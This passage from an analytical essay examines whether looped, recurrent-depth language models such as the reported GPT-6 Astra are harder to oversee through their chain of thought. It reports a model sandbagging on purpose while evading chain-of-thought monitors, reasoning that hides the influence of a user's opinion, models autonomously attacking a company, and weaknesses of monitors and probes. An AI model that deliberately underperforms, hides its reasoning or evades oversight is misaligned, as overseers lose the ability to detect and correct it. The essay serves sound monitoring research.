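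Fu and colleagues' correction resembles the last test because it replaces part of the state with the decoded token's vector. It shows that the second pass can use the readable content, but adding Bob's vector to a state that already decodes as Bob doesn't show which part of the state the model normally uses. It would be more informative to insert another person's vector and check whether the model names that person's wife. A failure on this test would also be hard to interpret, because the original model was trained on states and may not accept token vectors in their place.

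Even a readout that the model uses may leave out something important. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by adding hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to questions. They trained CODI and SIM-CoT models to exploit the hints, then tried to detect when a hint had changed an answer. Classifiers that read text decoded from the latent tokens did about as well as a probe on the model's activations at the answer in mathematics, but worse than the probe on commonsense questions. The probe's advantage doesn't prove that the latent tokens held the missing information, since the model might not have used the hint until it wrote the answer.

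## Whether looped models are harder to oversee than deeper ones

AI companies monitor their models partly by having a person or a second model read the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. This misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* set off a public dispute over whether looping makes the problem worse. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source had told the outlet that OpenAI built its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth.

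Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers also said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. In these replies, OpenAI did not say how many passes Astra uses or whether it had trained Astra to run more. Astra still writes a chain of thought, as Huginn and Ouro can, although Kahn describes the final answer as a looped model's only readable output.

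### How much Astra's written reasoning gives away

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in how well monitors can use that chain of thought. In the main tests, a second model had to answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (TPR) with the share of innocent cases that it clears (TNR):

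g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that saw only the prompt and the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in several test settings but remained in others. In one setting where it remained, a patient's opinion could shift Astra's answers to health questions while the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion.

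Astra was even harder to monitor when OpenAI told it to avoid detection. In one test, Astra had to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose. A monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. But Astra could not conceal reasoning that it needed to write down. During a coding task, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that take it at least 1,000 tokens, and a monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time.

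How far a monitor can rely on the text therefore depends on how much Astra can do without writing. The UK AI Security Institute measured this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Researchers fit a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, for example

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, the institute put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

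*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent estimate, had too few failures to estimate h because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The paper added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, so its result depends partly on that assumption.

None of this shows that looping caused the change. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought, which is one part of the change. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also found that this control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning, but its statement about architecture doesn't cover that ability.

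GPT-4 could do little in a single step, as Hashim points out. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, going by Pachocki's comparison, and can still solve half-hour problems without writing, most of the improvement probably came from something other than depth, such as its size or training. This helps OpenAI's case because it makes looping unlikely to be the main cause. It also weakens the case because it means a limit on depth gives little assurance about how much a model can do unseen.

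### Deeper than what?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The case for alarm is that written reasoning helps monitors mainly because models have to write to solve hard tasks. As models learn to do more without writing, monitors can see the reasoning behind fewer tasks, and looping adds this ability without the extra memory a larger model needs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave Kahn an example of what monitors could lose. In July, several OpenAI models had autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

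Others hold that the difficulty of oversight depends on effective depth, so 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. There is a good structural argument for this. In either model, a chain of computation between one written token and the next can go through at most 64 virtual layers, because attention doesn't send information back to an earlier layer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which builds on earlier work at Google DeepMind. It is a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture allows without readable text in between.

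Latent tokens are a larger departure by this measure. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. With six latent tokens, Coconut can send information through those layers seven times before it writes anything, for a total of 84 layers, and each further latent token adds 12. A loop with three or four passes has a fixed limit, however long the text gets.

At equal depth, a looped model may even be capable of less unwritten reasoning than an ordinary one. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary 112-layer model beat both looped models with 112 virtual layers on all three benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence, since the scores don't isolate unwritten reasoning, but it suggests that a deeper model's additional weights are useful for more than storing facts.

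Much of the disagreement comes from comparing looped models with different alternatives. If a developer would otherwise have trained an equally deep model without loops, looping probably doesn't make oversight much harder. But developers often choose looping because the deeper model would take too much memory. If the realistic alternative is to run the same layers once, looping adds room for unwritten reasoning. Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding chains of thought. Looping leaves the written chain of thought in place, but it can reduce how much text a model needs.

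Weight tying restricts the passes less than some researchers assume when they expect it to make looped states easier to read. The frozen layers that Wu and colleagues steered, for example, could take either one step or two. Weight tying makes some tools easier to build, but so far it has not made the reasoning easier to recover.

### The number of passes as a dial

Another worry is that after release, a developer can increase the number of passes in a looped model by changing a setting, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model requires more training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Several experts told Kahn that this precedent alarmed them more than Astra itself did.

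Adding passes takes little effort, but running them takes much more computation. Only half of Inkling 2 Mini's layers repeat, so doubling its depth would take seven passes instead of three, and doubling it again would take 15. Each doubling roughly doubles the computation per token. Extra passes can also make a model worse, as they did in Ouro. These drawbacks should slow a race towards hundreds of passes, but a company could still use more passes on its most valuable tasks.

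Outsiders can't judge whether looped models are harder to oversee than deeper ones without information from developers. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. For a looped model, the most useful evidence would be results from the same monitorability tests at each number of passes, including more passes than the company currently uses.

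### One model at different numbers of passes

Thinking Machines published results of this kind in November 2026. Its researchers used the variable-loop model released alongside Inkling 2 Mini, so they could change the number of passes without changing the weights.

| Measure | Result with more passes |
|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning | Rose from 16 seconds at one pass to 37 at three |
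| Serial reasoning benchmark | Improved out to ten passes, twice the number used in training |
| Long-context benchmarks | Improved |
| Knowledge benchmarks | No improvement |
| Chain of thought | Shorter but still legible |
| Agentic sabotage tests | No upward trend |

The first result is the clearest evidence that looping increases what a model can do without writing. With three passes, the variable-loop model's horizon grew by a factor of 2.3, and its depth doubled if it has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times Sol's. The two figures come from different models and tests, but a similar increase in depth would probably explain only part of Astra's gain over Sol.

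The gain from running up to ten passes required no retraining, which makes the worry about adjusting the number of passes more concrete. But the gain was on one benchmark of serial reasoning, and the knowledge results show that other abilities may not improve with more passes. Planning to evade oversight may not benefit as much as solving a puzzle does, because it may depend more on what the model knows about its surroundings.

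The chain of thought stayed legible, which is good news, but a monitor also needs it to contain the relevant evidence. Most of Astra's loss of monitorability came from short or empty reasoning, even though people could still understand most of what it wrote. A chain of thought that gets shorter with each pass could become less useful in the same way, even if every sentence remains readable. Looped models don't always write less than their rivals, though. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini produced about 152,000 tokens per task on its index, compared with 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B, which had the same overall score and about five times as many active parameters.

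The sabotage result is the hardest to extend to larger models. A flat trend could mean that more passes don't make a model more inclined to sabotage its work, or that the model remained too weak for the extra passes to matter. The model's horizon was 37 seconds, so the second explanation is plausible. These tests would be more informative on a model that can already complete the sabotage when told to.

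Comparing one pass with three also cannot separate the effect of looping from the effect of depth, because adding layers with their own weights might have had the same result. A direct test would be to train an ordinary model on the same data, with as many layers as the looped model has virtual layers, match the two models on ability without written reasoning, and compare how well monitors perform on each. If the looped model were still harder to monitor, its recurrence would be the likely cause.

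### What a monitor of internal states would need

The alternative to reading a model's text is to read its hidden states while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the Astra findings that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. Anthropic's interpretability team reached a similar view in December, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey's reasons include Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He calls for improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly.

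Such a monitor has to be fast enough to stop an action before it does harm. A linear probe easily meets this requirement. On Huginn, it needs 5,280 multiplications per token on each pass, a tiny fraction of the computation in the pass itself. The coda lens is much slower because it adds two layers and a vocabulary readout to every four-layer pass, which would increase the loop's computation by half or more. Attribution graphs need a separate analysis of each prompt, so they are better suited to investigations after an incident. Those investigations still require saved data. At two bytes per number, the states from 32 passes of Huginn take up about 3.4 gigabytes for a 10,000-token answer.

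A monitor for a looped model has to cover every pass, since the final state may not contain the steps that led to the answer. If its builders train it on passes one to five and the developer later runs ten, it will receive states from passes that its training didn't cover. Developers should therefore retest the monitor whenever they increase the number of passes.

Reading more passes creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless states on each pass, and a single flag triggers an alarm. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate for one token would be 3% after three passes and 27% after 32. Real errors would overlap, especially once the state settles, so the actual rate should be lower. Developers would have to measure it over whole tasks, because it can't be calculated from the error rate of one pass.

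Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when misbehaviour is rare. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misaligned actions. Suppose all 34 flags were correct, and a new monitor caught every one of those runs but also flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 542 false alarms, and only 6% of its alarms would be real. Staff could not stop work for each alarm, so the monitor might be more useful for choosing which runs to examine.

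A monitor may also score well in testing for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. Linear probes at every loop depth perfectly separated inputs with the leak from those without it, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. The probes could have been detecting only the leak in the prompt, not what the model did with it. A monitor of internal states should therefore have to outperform one that reads only the input.

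OpenAI's test of deliberate mistakes could supply harder cases. Reading the chain of thought mostly fails there, so a monitor of internal states could do better. Comparing runs with and without the instruction to fail would repeat the problem Fatima found, since a probe could detect the instruction instead. A better test would keep the instruction the same and compare questions Astra got wrong on purpose with questions it still answered correctly.
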